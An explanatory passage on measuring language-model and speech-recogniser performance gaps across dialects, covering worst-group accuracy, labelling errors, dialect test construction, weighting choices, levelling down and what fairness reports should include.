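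No equally simple formula corrects the lowest score, but a tester can limit the problem by using half of the questions to find the worst-served group and the other half to score it. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) suggests averaging the scores of the three lowest-scoring groups instead of reporting only the lowest. Choosing training settings for image classifiers this way almost always gave fairer results in the paper's tests with many groups.

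It is also uncertain which group is served worst. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) compares groups twice, once after adding 1.64 standard errors to each score and once after subtracting them. Suppose a model scores 68% on 25 questions in one dialect and 72% on 900 questions in another. The ranges are roughly 53% to 83% and 70% to 74%. The model could be doing much worse on the first dialect, but the evidence of a problem is far stronger for the second, because its range goes no higher than 74%. It makes sense to collect more questions in the first dialect and start improving the model on the second.

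The tester should also choose the groups before seeing any results. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) points out that any imperfect classifier has a worst-group accuracy of zero if one group is made up entirely of its mistakes.

### Wrong labels usually hide part of the gap

If the tester relies on a classifier to say which questions are in the dialect, its mistakes mix the two groups together. When those mistakes have nothing to do with whether the model answers correctly:

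measured gap = true gap × (dialect's share of flagged questions − dialect's share of unflagged questions)

With the classifier from the earlier example, 46% of flagged texts and 1% of unflagged ones are in the dialect, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 4.5 points. A tester who knows those two shares can divide the measured gap by their difference to recover the true gap, but this more than doubles the standard error.

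Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, prove a similar result for tests of whether a platform shows job advertisements to fewer Black users. If the platform responds to people's true race but the auditor guesses it from names and addresses, the measured bias is always smaller than the true bias. In North Carolina voter records, 47% of the people whom this method labelled Black at one common setting were white.

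Labelling mistakes can also exaggerate a gap. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, imagine a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. Seventy per cent of the rich neighbourhood belongs to one race and 70% of the poor neighbourhood to another, so the true gap in approval rates is 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone the majority race of their neighbourhood measures a gap of 100 points, because everyone mislabelled in the rich neighbourhood was approved and everyone mislabelled in the poor one was rejected.

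This could easily happen with dialects. Suppose a model gets 80% of standard-variety questions right. Half of the dialect questions have many dialect features, and it gets 60% of those right. The other half have few, and it gets 80% of those right. The true gap between the dialect and the standard variety is 10 points, but a classifier that catches only the questions with many dialect features will show a gap of 20.

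Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, suggest calculating the gap under a range of assumptions about such mistakes. They weight each example by its probability of belonging to the group, then consider how far off those probabilities might be when the model is right and when it is wrong. Small errors in the probabilities can change the result a lot for a rare group. Suppose a dialect makes up 5% of questions, and a model's measured error rate is 25% on the dialect and 20.5% overall. If the probabilities are on average 1 percentage point too low on questions the model gets wrong and 0.26 points too high on the others, its true error rate on the dialect is 29%.

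### Four ways to build a dialect test

The source of the questions matters as much as their number. Testers have used four main methods, and each can answer different questions.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that convert standard text | Which grammatical features cause mistakes | How well the model handles the way people really write |
| Speakers rewriting standard questions | Whether the same question gets a worse answer in the dialect | How the model does on the subjects speakers would choose themselves |
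| Natural text | How the model treats writing that nobody produced for a test | Whether its answers are correct, unless people add the right answers |
| The same sentences spoken in every region | Which dialects a speech recogniser handles worst | How it does on unplanned conversation |

Rule-based rewrites take little effort, and a tester can switch on one feature at a time. But they tend to understate the problem, as Lin and colleagues found when they compared them with human rewrites.

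Having dialect speakers rewrite standard questions is the best way to measure a gap in accuracy. Both versions of a question have the same answer, so the tester can compare them in pairs, which removes the noise from some questions being harder than others. Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,200 standard questions and 77% on the rewrites. If it gets 8% of pairs right only in the standard variety and 5% right only in the dialect, the standard error on the 3-point gap is 1.0 point. If the two varieties used unrelated questions, the standard error would be 1.7 points, and the tester couldn't rule out that the gap was due to chance.

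*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* introduced REAL-AAE, the largest collection of natural text paired with standard versions, in July 2026. The collection began with 17,495 tweets of at least ten words from accounts that an earlier project had linked to African American users. A language model translated each tweet into standard English and then translated the result back into the dialect. Removing a few failures left 17,479 sets, each containing the original tweet and its two translations.

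The paper's sentiment test used the translation back into the dialect as a second dialect version, to rule out translation errors. Three native speakers from the research team also checked 2,000 sets. In 91.3% of cases, all three agreed on whether the meaning had survived. That figure measures agreement between the judges, not the share of translations that were accurate.

REAL-AAE is limited because its dialect samples are tweets, which differ from speech and formal writing, and because none of its judges came from the South. It also has no answer key, so it can reveal inconsistent treatment but not how often a model is wrong. All six models in the paper predicted standard continuations of a tweet more easily than dialect ones, even after an opening in the dialect. But a machine wrote the standard versions, so some of that difference could arise because machine-written text is easier to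 predict than tweets.

*STT4SG-350* (Plüss, Deriu and colleagues, 2023) includes a speech test set that samples the seven Swiss German dialect regions equally. People from every region recorded the same 3,515 sentences, so each region supplies a seventh of the test, although Valais has about 100,000 German speakers, roughly 2% of the total, and Zurich has 1.6 million. An unweighted average counts every region equally, so a tester who wants a score for the typical speaker has to weight the regions by population.

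The participants saw each sentence in Standard German, translated it in their heads and said the translation aloud. Plüss and colleagues estimate that collecting speech this way cost four to six times less than transcribing existing recordings, but they warn that it can make people's speech more like Standard German. They also expect speech recognisers to do much worse on spontaneous speech.

The number of speakers limits such a test more than the number of sentences does. The test includes at least eight speakers per region, and all the Valais speakers are women. If a recogniser's accuracy typically varies by 5 points between speakers, the average for a region with eight speakers has a standard error of 1.8 points, however many sentences each speaker reads.

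### What should the score reward?

Once every group has a reliable score, the developer still has to choose a model. Besides average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) defines a score that weights every group equally.

In 2022, Damián Blasi, Antonios Anastasopoulos and Graham Neubig proposed a family of scores for comparing language technology across the world's languages. The scores weight each language by the demand for it, measured by its number of speakers raised to an adjustable power. The power ranges from 1, which weights languages by prevalence, to 0, which weights them equally.

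The table applies these scores to four imaginary models, again with 2% of users writing in the dialect.

| Model | Dialect (%) | Standard (%) | Prevalence weights | Demand weights, power of 0.5 | Equal weights | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 75.0 | 70 | 10 |
| B | 76 | 79 | 78.9 | 78.6 | 77.5 | 76 | 3 |
| C | 74 | 74 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 74 | 0 |
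| D | 69 | 69 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 69 | 0 |

Model A scores best with prevalence weights and, narrowly, with demand weights at a power of 0.5. Model B scores best with equal weights and on worst-group accuracy. The choice of weights is a value judgement about how much each user should count. With prevalence weights, every user counts the same. With a power of 0.5, each dialect user counts seven times as much as each standard user, and with equal weights, 49 times as much.

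Equal weights also depend on how the tester divides people up. If the tester split the standard variety into British and American, the dialect's weight would fall from a half to a third, even though its speakers hadn't changed.

Weights that measure demand by current use, instead of by number of speakers, would count a badly served group for less and less, because people stop using a tool that serves them badly. Hashimoto and colleagues made the same assumption about users in their autocomplete simulation.

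### The case for the worst-off

One argument for worst-group accuracy comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that people who didn't know what position they would hold in society would choose basic institutions that did best by the worst-off. Someone who didn't know which dialect they would grow up speaking might choose a language model the same way. Nobody chooses their first dialect, and the people a model misreads may also be misjudged by employers and teachers.

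The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the highest average welfare. Average welfare can differ from average accuracy, because a wrong answer may do more harm to people who already get many of them. If it does, his reasoning supports giving a minority dialect more weight than its prevalence alone would, though not all the weight.

That limit matters when choosing between models A and C. Worst-group accuracy ranks C above A, but for every 10,000 user questions, switching from A to C would give dialect speakers 8 more correct answers and everyone else 588 fewer. Switching from A to B would give dialect speakers 12 more and everyone else 98 fewer, which is much easier to defend.

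### Closing a gap by making things worse

Model D has no gap between the groups, but both do worse than with Model A. Mittelstadt and colleagues (2023) call this levelling down. Tomar (2025) summarises it in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* as making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else.

Tomar measured levelling down in models that predict things like income and employment from American census records. One method for making such models fairer sets a separate cut-off for each group so that the groups have equal error rates. It lowered both overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy by 13.3 points. Some levelling down is built into this method, because equal error rates can't be better than what the model can achieve for its hardest group.

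Tomar looked at cases in which a method had narrowed a gap by race or sex, and checked whether it had also widened the gap between combined groups, such as Black women and white men, or lowered accuracy for the worst-served combined group. The separate cut-offs caused at least one of these harms in 94% of cases, compared with 36% and 30% for two methods that change the training data, one of them reweighting. The figure for rerunning ordinary training with a different random seed was 55%, so the methods that changed the data caused these harms no more often than chance.

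The levelling-down objection is strongest against scores that reward a small gap between groups. It has less force against worst-group accuracy, which rises only if the worst-served group gains. Worst-group accuracy can justify a gain for that group that comes with large losses for other groups, as with Model C, but it can never justify a change that makes results worse for every group.

Relative accuracy sometimes matters in itself. If an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, and the model misreads only some of them, such as dialect speakers, those applicants are at a disadvantage, so the gap is worth tracking in hiring. This doesn't justify accepting Model D as a homework tutor, because a dialect speaker gains nothing when other pupils get worse explanations.

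Setting a minimum for standard accuracy avoids most of these problems. For example, the developer could choose the model with the highest dialect accuracy among those that lower standard accuracy by no more than one point. Model B passes, and Models C and D fail. Enforcing this limit takes a large test. If the old and new models differ in whether they answer correctly on 6% of 1,000 standard questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 0.8 points. The developer would need several thousand questions to be confident that a measured loss of half a point wasn't a true loss of more than one.

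### What to report

Testers should publish each group's score with its uncertainty, so that readers can apply their own weights. For Model A and the equal sample, a report could give 70% for the dialect (95% interval 67% to 73%), 80% for the standard variety (78% to 82%), and a gap of 10 points (6 to 14). It should also give the number of questions and speakers in each group, how the tester assigned questions to groups, and the prevalence used to weight any average.

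The same table should include the previous model's scores, to show whether the gap narrowed while scores fell for both groups. Tomar also recommends repeating the whole evaluation with a different random seed and reporting how much the results change. In Tomar's tests, the worst-served group changed in 58% of comparisons between such reruns.
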